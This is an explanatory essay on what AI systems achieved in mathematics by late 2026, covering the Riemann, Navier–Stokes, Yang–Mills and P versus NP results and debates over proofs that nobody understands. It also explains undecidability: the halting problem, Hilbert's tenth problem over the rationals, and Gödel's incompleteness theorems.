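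The model achieved this 6% success rate on open research problems and in little time. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average published result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The quasi-Riemann proof was an exception and probably took much longer. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the typical cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failures cost about the same, OpenAI spent between $1,700 and $17,000 for each full solution, compared with at least $10 million for Navier–Stokes.

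Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples, which can be lucky finds like the Jacobian one. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement by argument.

A failure in this release shows that one model, usually in one attempt, did not find a proof with a modest amount of computing. The three hours is an average for the published results, and OpenAI did not give a figure for the failures. A failure is some evidence that a problem is hard, but hardly any that it is unsolvable. The Riemann hypothesis counted as a failure in August and had a proof by November. Some of the 3,628 problems may have no solution that any amount of thinking could find, but a failed attempt does not show which ones.

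It is also difficult to predict what more attempts would achieve, because the success rate from one round doesn't show whether the unsolved problems are beyond the model's reach. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of solving any given problem, a hundred attempts at every problem would solve 99.8% of them. If instead 6% of the problems were within the model's reach and the rest were not, a hundred attempts would still solve only 6%. The truth is presumably in between, since attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, but some randomness remains.

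In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would solve about 99% of current mathematical questions by the end of 2026. *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes this as an extreme view, and the October release gives little support for it. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which uses AI models to rank problems by importance, also gives it little support. Its 6 October edition classed 238 of the 500 problems as open and another 243 as open with special cases solved. The list is meant to contain unsolved problems, so these counts don't measure a failure rate, but they show that important questions, including Goldbach's conjecture, remained open.

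### The Millennium problems in December 2026

The seven prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 are a smaller but better-known test. Mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026. The table is based on 陳's account of 29 November, whose headline credits AI with two and a half of the seven.

| Problem | What it asks | State |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Whether a certain simple property identifies the three-dimensional sphere | Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–2003 |
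| Riemann hypothesis | Whether the zeta function's non-trivial zeros all lie on one line | Proved in November 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes | Whether smooth fluid flow can break down | It can, with an external force (September) and without one (November) |
| Yang–Mills existence and mass gap | Whether the theory behind the strong nuclear force exists mathematically, and whether its lightest particle has a mass above zero | Existence proved, mass gap open |
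| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Whether a related function reveals how many fractional solutions certain cubic equations have | Open, with partial results from OpenAI |
| Hodge conjecture | Whether polynomial equations can build certain geometric features of a space | Open, with partial results from OpenAI |
| P versus NP | Whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve | Open |

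Yang–Mills theory describes the force that binds quarks together inside protons. Physicists use it successfully, but the first part of the prize problem is to prove that the theory makes complete mathematical sense. OpenAI announced a Lean proof of this on 26 October. On 9 November, a five-member panel chosen by OpenAI and led by the Nobel laureate David Gross accepted the proof, while admitting that they did not fully understand it. OpenAI also has a 1,147-page written proof, which it had not published by the end of November.

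The other half of the problem is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that creating anything from empty space takes at least some fixed amount of energy. If the theory allowed particles with arbitrarily small masses, there would be no such minimum. The Clay Institute awards the prize only for solving both halves.

No one has yet received a prize for the 2026 results. The institute requires publication in a journal and then at least two years of acceptance by mathematicians. Thinking faster doesn't speed up this process, which delays the award but not the answer. OpenAI has said it won't apply for the Navier–Stokes prize.

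### P versus NP

Suppose someone wants to know whether any selection from a list of a hundred positive and negative whole numbers adds up to exactly zero. Checking a proposed selection takes one sum, but trying every selection could take about 10<sup>30</sup>. P versus NP is the question of whether problems like this, whose solutions are quick to check, always have a much faster method that nobody has found.

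P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class in which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. Most researchers believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971. In October, OpenAI announced a refutation of a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, but that does not settle P versus NP.

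The problem is unusual because mathematicians have proved that three broad families of methods cannot solve it, as Maier (2026) explains in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*.

Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found the first barrier, relativization, in 1975. They considered algorithms with access to an oracle, a black box that instantly answers questions of a particular kind. Many proofs about algorithms remain valid whichever oracle is used. They constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. A proof that worked with every oracle would have to reach the same conclusion for both, so no such proof can settle whether P equals NP.

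The second barrier concerns circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. To show that P and NP differ, it would be enough to show that some problem in NP needs circuits that grow faster than any fixed power of the input size. A natural way to do this is to find an easily tested property that most possible functions have but that functions with small circuits lack. In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that such proofs, which they called natural proofs, cannot work if a strong form of cryptography is possible. That cryptography relies on functions that have small circuits but look random, and testing for the property would distinguish them from truly random functions.

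By then, researchers had got past the first barrier by translating logical formulas into polynomials and reasoning about those. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson gave the algorithms access to a polynomial version of the oracle as well, and showed that these methods still could not determine whether P and NP were equal. They called this barrier algebrization.

These barriers limit particular methods but do not show that the problem is unsolvable. Assuming the cryptography is sound, an AI that used only natural proofs would fail even if it thought for a million years, while one that found a new kind of argument might succeed quickly. P versus NP is therefore a better test of whether AI can produce new ideas than of how long it can think.

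The best proofs so far for general circuits show only that certain explicit problems need slightly more than three gates per input, or a little over 3,000 gates for a problem with 1,000 inputs. A circuit-based proof that P and NP differ would have to show that the number of gates needed grows faster than the square of the number of inputs, the cube and every other fixed power.

On 22 November a design-software company called Brilliant set AI agents to work on the P versus NP problem in public, on the website pequalnp.com. Thirty agents direct 87 others in six lines of attack, one of which looks for a fast algorithm that would prove P equals NP. Some agents write informal arguments, and others translate the surviving ones into Lean. Another group tests each new approach against the three barriers, but its verdicts are AI judgements that Lean has not checked.

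After about 20 hours, the 117 agents had produced 457 lemmas, or small intermediate theorems, that Lean accepted. Many were formal versions of known results. One new lemma showed that a certain kind of wire in a smallest possible circuit can feed at most two gates. None of the six approaches had reached a checked milestone. Maier warns that the site's live counters measure activity rather than progress, since nobody knows how many lemmas a solution would need or whether these lead towards one.

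Twenty hours of work by 117 agents is 2,340 agent-hours, less than 0.3% of what OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes, so the lack of an answer by then means little. Maier suggests waiting for a checked result that experts would recognise as new, such as a better lower bound on the size of some type of circuit.

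## Whether a proof nobody understands solves a problem

In November 2026 mathematicians learned that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but hardly any could say why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Whether the problem is solved depends partly on what people wanted from a solution.

A solution can give people a truth value, which is just whether a statement is true or false. It can also give them a checked proof, so they don't have to trust whoever announced the answer, and an explanation, which is an argument they can follow and use on other problems.

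If a completely reliable machine printed "true" when asked about Goldbach's conjecture, mathematicians would know that the conjecture and its consequences are true, but not why. With an unreadable Lean proof, they could stop relying on the machine's reputation. But they would still need an explanation to see whether the same idea might work for the twin prime conjecture.

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede draw much the same distinction between a logical proof, which a machine can check, and an intelligible one, which people can understand. For most of history mathematicians got both at once, because nobody could write a very complicated valid proof without grasping its main ideas. With AI they can now get a logical proof that isn't intelligible.

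Knowing whether a statement is true can be useful even without understanding its proof. Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers in 1976, which Eric Bach later sharpened. To test a 100-digit number, a computer checks it against about 106,000 smaller numbers. If none of them shows that it is composite, it is prime, provided that the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. The November proof removed that condition, so people can rely on the test without reading the proof.

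Most of the known consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already followed from October's quasi-Riemann result, as Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine. Learning whether the full hypothesis was true therefore added less than its fame suggests, and much of what mathematicians still wanted was the explanation.

### Making the Riemann proof readable

The figure of 250,000 pages for the written version of the Riemann proof was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge admitted this three days after the release, and puts the real length at about 60,000 pages. Someone reading ten pages a day would still need more than 16 years to finish it.

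Alpöge also suspected, correctly, that most of the proof was unnecessary. Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, then cut the Lean code more than 200-fold within five days (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Several people have tried to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language but have not yet explained all of it.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Length | What it leaves unproved |
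|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof | 20 November | About 17 million lines | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | 22 November | 265 pages | The main inequality |
| Sernau's Lean proof, readable edition | 25 November | About 300,000 lines | Nothing |
| Sernau's Lean proof, compact edition | 25 November | About 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* | 2 December | A short derivation | The main arithmetic bound |

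*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into one difficult estimate, which is the missing part, and two fairly standard steps. The estimate puts an upper limit on a running total computed from the primes. The limit holds throughout certain long stretches of numbers, and there are such stretches beyond any given number. The first standard step shows that a zero of the zeta function to the right of the centre line would push the total over the limit, so no such zero exists. The second uses a known symmetry of the function to rule out zeros on the left as well.

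A number theorist can therefore already follow how the estimate leads to the Riemann hypothesis, but not why the estimate holds. Rubinstein's guide reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expected that mathematicians would probably need years to explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, because they work at "biological speeds". That estimate may be too pessimistic, given how quickly Sernau and Claude shortened the code. But shorter code is not necessarily easier to understand, and Sernau's readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one.

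### The Unique Games proof

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about how hard it is to find an answer even close to the best one. Suppose a company wants to divide its staff into two teams, with as many pairs of rivals as possible on different teams. Since the 1990s computer scientists have had a fast algorithm that separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division. If the conjecture is true, a fast algorithm that guaranteed 88% would prove that P equals NP.

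The results that OpenAI released on 6 October included a proof with a Lean certificate. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had been working towards such a proof for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes the messages she sent him that evening. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It relied on earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results, and many of the citations seemed irrelevant. The proof centred on a strange recursive code, unlike the ones researchers normally use for such problems. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what a key component was supposed to guarantee, and it put the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

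These were first impressions, so they are weak evidence that people will never understand the proof. Moshkovitz herself thought there was a lot to learn from it. She had also gained something just from learning that the conjecture was true, because many of her colleagues had doubted it and she never had. But she suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist. She would presumably be glad to have such a proof, even though it would make nobody more certain of the result.

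Moshkovitz could assume that the text described a valid proof, but that assumption is not always safe. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The Lean check supports the conclusion, but a mathematician who studies the written proof may be learning an argument that no program has checked.

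People can also write a readable argument that doesn't prove its conclusion. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. A colleague had been reading it for months. Torres notes that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people, with help from AI models, had reported problems in it.

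### Whether understanding is what mathematics produces

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens by quoting the geometer Bill Thurston, who wrote that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." Bessis, who left mathematics to found a machine-learning company, illustrates this with one of his own best theorems, which was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true, and then finding concepts that made it easy to state. He later used one of the definitions to solve a well-known problem, and that solution did far more for his reputation than the definition had.

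Even if Bessis is right, AI may be able to do this part of mathematics too, because inventing a good definition is also thinking.

De Toffoli and Duede take the stricter view that an answer without an intelligible proof isn't a solution. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they add that a proof is special because people can in principle check it for themselves. They concede that in practice mathematicians often trust one another about results outside their own fields. Someone who accepts the Riemann proof instead trusts several independent proof checkers, and can run them again. So the lack of an explanation is a real loss, but it is no reason to doubt the answer. Whether to call the problem "solved" then depends mostly on how one defines the word.

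AI can also help explain proofs. Rubinstein wrote the 265-page guide with Claude and two other AI systems, and Moshkovitz needed Astra to understand a paper by another OpenAI model. People have had some success too. By 19 October, less than two weeks after the quasi-Riemann proof appeared, number theorists had worked out much of it, probably partly because it used techniques that some of them had pioneered.

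The proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist is an even better example. Such a zero of a Dirichlet *L*-function would lie unusually close to 1, and for decades number theorists could not rule them out. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an OpenAI model ruled them out in eight pages. Bill Banks of the University of Missouri then wrote a 19-page explanation, Bryce Kerr found a six-page proof, and Ben Green of Oxford shortened it to five.

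The generalised Riemann hypothesis also rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, so since November nobody has needed Green's five pages to know that there are none. But those pages are still a much better place to learn why than Alpöge's 17 million lines.

An explanation has to make sense to particular readers, while a theorem is true whether or not anyone understands it. An AI limited to thought alone could write an explanation and guess from published mathematics what people would find clear, but it couldn't ask them whether they had followed it. Even if the AI thought a million times faster, people would still read at the same speed.

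### Why good problems can run out

Tao worried that AI could use up a good problem without teaching mathematicians much. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, he pointed out that the answer would make little difference to weather forecasting, because people already know from experience how well fluid simulations work. The problem was valuable largely as a source of new mathematics, and a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose.

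Tao (2026) argued on 8 September that worthwhile problems can run short even though mathematicians can always invent more, just as a country surrounded by an ocean can run short of drinking water. He gave the example of working out the 10<sup>10<sup>10</sup></sup>th digit of pi. The position is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and known methods would need far more computation than anyone could carry out. Even if a machine found the digit, mathematicians would learn only that it was, say, a 7. Most possible problems are either like this or too easy to teach anyone anything.

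Good problems often come from understanding earlier solutions. For example, mathematicians lowered Yitang Zhang's bound on prime gaps by studying his method and finding where it was wasteful. They could hardly have done so if they had known only that his bound was correct. An answer without an explanation therefore raises fewer new questions for human mathematicians, though an AI that understood its own proofs might find the next questions on its own.

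Tao's remedy, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, is for mathematicians to care less about who proves a result first and more about giving it "its right proof rather than its first proof". Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, similarly proposes that a new "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit comparable to that traditionally given for proving an open problem.

### How progress could stall anyway

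In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) describes how progress could stall if nobody made such changes, even if AI became reliably superhuman at mathematics. He says this is not a prediction.

The story begins with things that had already happened by August 2026. The number of papers was rising sharply, while people were posting fewer questions and answers on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians help each other. Three groups had produced very similar proofs of the same conjecture at almost the same time, and at least two of the groups had used AI.

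In Litt's scenario, by 2027 the best way to get ahead is to treat AI as a slot machine for conjectures. A mathematician can produce several short, correct papers a day without reading them, and nobody else reads them. People stop discussing unfinished work, because somebody else could use a model to complete it from a few key ideas and get the credit. Several colleagues had already told Litt they were keeping quiet for this reason.

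In 2028 AI translates much of the existing literature into formal proofs and repairs many mistakes. Mathematicians can trust the statements more, but they find it harder to trust the ideas, because the formal version may differ from the text without anyone noticing. From 2029 the models also build theories and choose conjectures. It is no longer clear who is engaging with the results, or how anyone would train new mathematicians.

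In Litt's scenario, the AI never stops proving theorems, so progress stalls only if progress means what people understand. By that standard, the early evidence is mixed. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. But that was the most famous problem in mathematics. The scenario seems more plausible for the hundreds of lesser results that OpenAI released in October, few of which will ever attract such an audience.

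### Who decides which problems matter

If "all problems solved" means knowing whether each conjecture on a list is true or false, then a proof or disproof is enough to solve the Riemann hypothesis or the Unique Games Conjecture, even if nobody understands it. But if it means answering every question worth asking, somebody has to decide which questions those are.

An AI could partly judge by thought alone which questions matter, though no proof checker could confirm its judgment. It could study which past problems led to new methods, and work out how much would follow from a new conjecture before trying to prove it. A question about a single digit of pi would do badly on both counts. But people also pursue questions because they find them beautiful or want to understand something that confuses them, and their interests change as they learn.

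The AI would therefore have to predict what people will care about or use a standard of its own. If it used its own, it might answer every question it considered important and still leave some that mathematicians wanted to pursue. Even if it answered those too, each new generation would have to learn the explanations from the beginning.

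## Problems that no algorithm can solve

Some problems have no algorithm that solves them, however fast the computer. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to write a single program that can tell, given any program and input, whether the given program will stop on that input or run forever.

A program that solved the halting problem could settle Goldbach's conjecture. A search for a counterexample takes a few lines of code and stops only if the conjecture is false, so the program would just need to determine whether that search ever stops.

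### Why no program can solve the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved essentially that no such program can exist. The usual modern version of the proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that somebody has written the program, and call it Tester. Given the text of any program and an input, Tester eventually answers either "stops" or "runs forever", and it is always right.
2. Use Tester to write another program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses Tester to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. There is nothing odd about such an input, since a program that counts words can count the words in its own text.
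3. Contrary then does the opposite. If Tester answers "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Tester answers "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Run Contrary on its own text. If Tester answers that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever. If Tester answers that it will run forever, it stops. Tester is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the first step.

The proof holds no matter how fast Tester is or how it works. Even if Tester contained every published theorem and a simulated superintelligence, and ran a million times faster, Contrary would still do the opposite of whatever Tester answered.

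For example, suppose a tester runs any program for a million steps, then answers "stops" if the program has stopped and "runs forever" if it hasn't. Contrary needs more than a million steps just to run this tester, so the tester answers "runs forever", and Contrary then stops. A tester that ran programs for a trillion steps would make the same mistake about its own version of Contrary, which stops after the trillionth step.

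*Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), classes Turing's result on the halting problem as a limit on deduction, separate from intractability, where the obstacle is a shortage of memory or computing power. It also mentions Rice's theorem, which extends the result from halting to almost any other question about what programs do.

### Equations with whole-number solutions

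The limit shown by the halting problem extends beyond programs that examine themselves. It also appears in ordinary mathematics, in a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900.

Hilbert hoped that mathematicians could prove or refute every mathematical statement. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), results in the 1930s ended that hope in general, but it survived in narrower questions, above all the tenth problem on his list. This problem asks for an algorithm that takes any polynomial equation with integer coefficients and any number of unknowns, and determines whether it has an integer solution.

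For some equations, it is easy to tell whether an integer solution exists. For example, *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5, while 6*x* + 9*y* = 5 has none, because the left side is always a multiple of 3. Other equations are much harder. Mathematicians searched for decades for a solution to *x*³ + *y*³ + *z*³ = 33 before Andrew Booker found one in 2019, in which each of the three numbers has 16 digits. As with Goldbach's conjecture, a search that has found nothing so far does not show whether there is anything to find.

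In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that the algorithm Hilbert asked for doesn't exist, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. The proof concerns sets of numbers that a program can list, which means it eventually prints every member and never prints anything else. Equations can describe some of these sets. For example, the even numbers are the values of *n* for which *n* = 2*x* has a whole-number solution. The four showed that every set a program can list, including the primes, has an equation of this kind, though the equation may need many more unknowns.

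Every program can be given a number. A program can run every program in turn, a few steps at a time, and print a program's number when it stops. The set of printed numbers must therefore have an equation. Putting one program's number into that equation gives a new equation that has a solution exactly when that program stops. An algorithm for Hilbert's problem would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Putting in the number of the Goldbach search program turns Goldbach's conjecture into the statement that one particular equation has no whole-number solution.

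Algorithms do exist for narrower classes of equations. If an equation has only one unknown, any whole-number solution other than zero must divide the constant term. For *x*³ − 7*x* + 6 = 0, the only candidates are 1, 2, 3, 6 and their negatives, of which 1, 2 and −3 work. Sun (2026), in *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, cites an earlier proof that the problem is undecidable for equations with nine unknowns. Matiyasevich and four co-authors studied how the number of unknowns and the degree affect whether an algorithm exists in *Diophantine Equations over ℤ* (Bayer, David and colleagues, 2025).

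### The 2026 proof for fractions

An equation can have solutions in fractions and none in whole numbers, as 2*x* = 1 does. The equation *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has whole-number solutions only when *x* = 3, but it has infinitely many solutions in fractions, including *x* = 1.29, *y* = 0.383. The 1970 proof therefore left open whether an algorithm could determine which equations have solutions in fractions.

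Mathematicians have extended the negative answer to many other number systems. In *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, Koymans and Pagano (2026) describe their proof for every infinite system that can be built from finitely many elements by addition, subtraction and multiplication. The fractions cannot be built this way, because the denominators of any finite set of fractions have only finitely many prime factors, and these operations never introduce a new one.

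The obvious way to prove that no algorithm works for fractions was to find an equation, involving *x* and some extra unknowns, that has a solution in fractions exactly when *x* is a whole number, but for decades nobody could find one. Adding such an equation for every unknown would turn any question about whole-number solutions into one about fractions. An algorithm for fractions would then solve Hilbert's original problem, which no algorithm can do.

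OpenAI's release of 6 October included a 62-page proof by its model that no algorithm exists for fractions either. Leech and colleagues explain that the model found a way to do without the missing equation. However, the proof depended on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed at the time. One guarantees that certain equations have solutions in fractions, and the other limits how large the numerators and denominators of certain fractions can be.

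The strategy is to copy whole-number arithmetic onto the points of an elliptic curve, such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. The point (3, 5) can represent the number 1. The tangent there meets the curve again at (1.29, 0.383), and reflecting that point in the horizontal axis gives the point for 2. Similar constructions with straight lines give the points for 3, 4 and so on, all with fractional coordinates. Any two numbers can be added by combining their points in this way. The proofs use more complicated curves, and the hard part is copying multiplication.

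*Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?* (Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux, 2026) credits the main strategy to Thanases Pheidas, who published it in 2000 and expected it to lead to this answer. OpenAI's paper doesn't cite him. Much of what the AI needed was already in the literature, as with the quasi-Riemann proof.

On 5 November E. Glazer released an AI-generated proof that the missing equation exists, and Ashay Burungale followed with a much more accessible proof. On 19 November Pasten and Vidaux (2026) wrote in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields* that, to the best of their knowledge, OpenAI's own proof had yet to be verified. Other researchers were still checking the proof Glazer released, but Pasten and Vidaux thought one could safely assume that Burungale's was complete, so the result no longer depended on OpenAI's proof.

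The later version by Bhargava and Burungale (2026), *A Diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ*, takes about 16 pages. It was inspired by OpenAI's approach but replaces the two companion results with theorems by other mathematicians. To handle multiplication, it uses the identity 2*mn* = (*m* + *n*)² − *m*² − *n*², so it only needs a way to square numbers. It then uses the fact that a fraction with denominator 7, if it is not a whole number, is at least 1/7 away from every whole number, as 22/7 is from 3. So if a fraction with denominator *n* lies in an interval shorter than 1/*n* that also contains a whole number, the fraction must be that whole number. The difficulty is expressing all this in polynomial equations.

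*ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns* (Sun, 2026) reports that the missing equation needs at most 26 extra unknowns. Adding it for each of nine whole-number unknowns would give 9 + 9 × 26 = 243 unknowns that can be fractions. Sun's more direct construction needs only 38, though it still uses one of OpenAI's two companion results.

Hilbert asked for an algorithm, so a proof that none exists answers his question completely. An AI and several mathematicians established this limit on what thought can solve by reasoning. The work also disproved Barry Mazur's 1992 conjecture that the fractional solutions of any system of polynomial equations, together with the points they approach, form finitely many connected pieces. Bhargava and Burungale's equation is a counterexample because *x* takes every whole-number value and no values in between, so the solutions form infinitely many pieces.

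### A class of questions and a single case

A class of questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. This does not show that any particular question in the class is unanswerable. For a single yes-or-no question, a correct algorithm always exists, because either the program that just prints "yes" or the one that just prints "no" is right. The difficulty with Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is finding out which program is right, and Turing's theorem gives no reason to think that this is impossible.

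Many cases of the halting problem are easy. For example, a program that only prints one word will stop. If a program takes no input and everything that can change as it runs fits into 20 bits of memory, it has only 1,048,576 possible states. Once it has run for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Real computers have far too many states for anyone to check this way, but the problem is still decidable given enough computing power.

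Turing's theorem by itself shows that any AI that never gives a wrong answer about halting must leave some question unanswered, though a different AI might answer it. This is weaker than Quanta Magazine's conclusion, drawn from the work of Kurt Gödel and Turing, that some mathematics can never be known. Suppose an AI never gives a wrong answer about halting, but sometimes thinks forever without giving one. If Contrary is built from this AI, and the AI is asked what Contrary does when run on its own text, either answer would be wrong. The AI therefore never answers, and Contrary runs forever waiting for it. A different AI could easily give the correct answer, that Contrary runs forever.

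For each AI that never makes a mistake, there are halting questions it can't answer, but the halting theorem doesn't identify any question that every possible AI would fail to answer. An AI working by thought alone can't overcome this limitation by improving itself, because its original program and data already determine every later version. To answer every halting question, it would need outside information that no program can compute.

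### Whether human minds escape the limit

A person who follows this argument can see that Contrary runs forever, although the AI can never give that answer. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a similar argument, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, to conclude that human minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose gave a version based on whether programs halt in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. If they are right, human mathematicians can do something that no AI on an ordinary computer could.

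The standard reply is that the person has worked out only that Contrary runs forever *if the AI never gives a wrong answer*, and the AI can work that out too. Neither of them has established that the AI never gives a wrong answer, and checking this would be extremely hard if the AI is as capable as a human mathematician. If the AI does make mistakes, Contrary may well stop.

People also have blind spots of this kind. One example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. He therefore cannot consistently assert it, which is what the sentence says, so it is true. Everyone else can point this out, but that hardly shows that their minds are more powerful than his.

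Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so the argument should be about what they could establish beyond doubt. This still assumes that human reasoning at its best is free of error and that people can know it is, and nobody has shown either. People also show little sign of an advantage in practice. For example, whether the Goldbach search ever stops is a halting question about a few lines of code, and people have been unable to answer it for 284 years.

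If human minds work like computer programs, they cannot solve the halting problem either, so this limit does not put an AI at a disadvantage to human mathematicians.

### Machines that could do more

So far the argument has assumed that an AI is an ordinary computer program. A Turing machine, Turing's model of a computer, follows a fixed list of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. As Yampolskiy explains, the Church–Turing thesis holds that such a machine can compute exactly what a person with unlimited resources could. He notes that people still dispute whether the thesis can be proved, but no known computer can compute anything that a Turing machine can't.

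Quantum computers can't solve these problems either, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though perhaps extremely slowly. Random choices don't help, because if a program flips coins and usually gets the right answer, an ordinary program can work through the possible sequences of flips until one answer accounts for more than half the probability.

A machine that could solve the halting problem would be a hypercomputer. The simplest design takes one second for its first step, half a second for the next, then a quarter, and so on, so it would complete infinitely many steps within two seconds. It could test every even number and turn on a light if it found a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If the light were still off after two seconds, the conjecture would be true.

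Known physics offers no way to build this machine. Its 80th step would have to take less time than light takes to cross a proton. Faster steps also need more energy, and enough energy in a small space would collapse into a black hole.

Another design uses a rotating black hole. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, an observer falling into one could receive signals from the entire infinite future of a computer outside, within a finite time on the observer's own clock. But the computer would have to run forever, with unlimited energy and memory. The signals would also reach the observer with ever higher energy, and physicists doubt that the inside of a real black hole matches these solutions.

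A third possibility is that the endless decimal digits of some physical quantity happen to encode the answers to all halting questions. No known theory predicts such a quantity, and every real measurement becomes unreliable after a limited number of digits. People would also have trouble recognising it, because no finite list of correct answers could prove that the remaining digits were right. Reading the digits would be an observation, so an AI that used them would not be working by thought alone.

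## Statements that the axioms of mathematics leave undecided

Turing's theorem rules out an algorithm for a whole class of questions, but any single question in the class may still have an answer that some AI could find. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, from 1931, show that for almost any list of axioms mathematicians might work from, some single statement can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. Logicians call such a statement independent of the axioms. A faster AI still could not find a proof or refutation from the same axioms, because none exists.

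### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

The theorem applies to axioms that meet three conditions, given here in the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, which includes an improvement by J. Barkley Rosser from 1936:

1. The axioms are consistent, meaning that they never prove both a statement and its opposite. Inconsistent axioms leave nothing undecided, but only because they prove every statement, true or false.
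2. A program can list them. Otherwise one could simply take every true statement about whole numbers as an axiom, but nobody would have a reliable way to tell which statements were on the list.
3. They are strong enough for basic arithmetic, including multiplication. Some axioms for addition alone do settle every statement about addition, but they can't even define a prime number.

Mathematicians can derive almost all accepted mathematics from the standard axioms of set theory, called ZFC. These axioms meet the second and third conditions, and hardly anyone doubts that they meet the first.

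Gödel's proof turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. A computer stores any text as a number, so every statement and every proof can have one. Checking whether one number encodes a valid proof of the statement that another number encodes is then a calculation, which arithmetic can describe. Gödel used this to construct a statement about whole numbers, usually called G, that is true exactly when the axioms do not prove G. The rest of the argument is short:

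1. Suppose the axioms prove G. Then some particular number encodes the proof, and a calculation confirms it. The axioms therefore also prove that G has a proof, which amounts to proving that G is false. This contradicts their consistency, so they don't prove G.
2. Since the axioms don't prove G, G is true.
3. Suppose the axioms refute G. Then they prove that some number encodes a proof of G, although none does. Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to exclude this. Rosser replaced G with a more complicated statement for which consistency is enough.

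The first step is simple enough to carry out from the axioms themselves, so they prove that *if* they are consistent, then G is true. If they also proved their own consistency, they would prove G, which they can't. Gödel used this argument to reach his second theorem, that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency (Detlefsen, 1998, *Gödel's theorems*).

### Why adding axioms moves the gap

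Adding G to the axioms doesn't settle every statement, because the longer list still meets all three conditions and so has a G of its own. Adding that one produces another, and even an infinite series of such additions leaves some statement undecided if a program can list the additions.

*CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that a version of Lean's logic, with the added assumption that every statement is either true or false, can prove the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. ZF can't prove this itself. But Lean's logic can't prove its own consistency either, so using it in place of ZF settles one statement and leaves another undecided.

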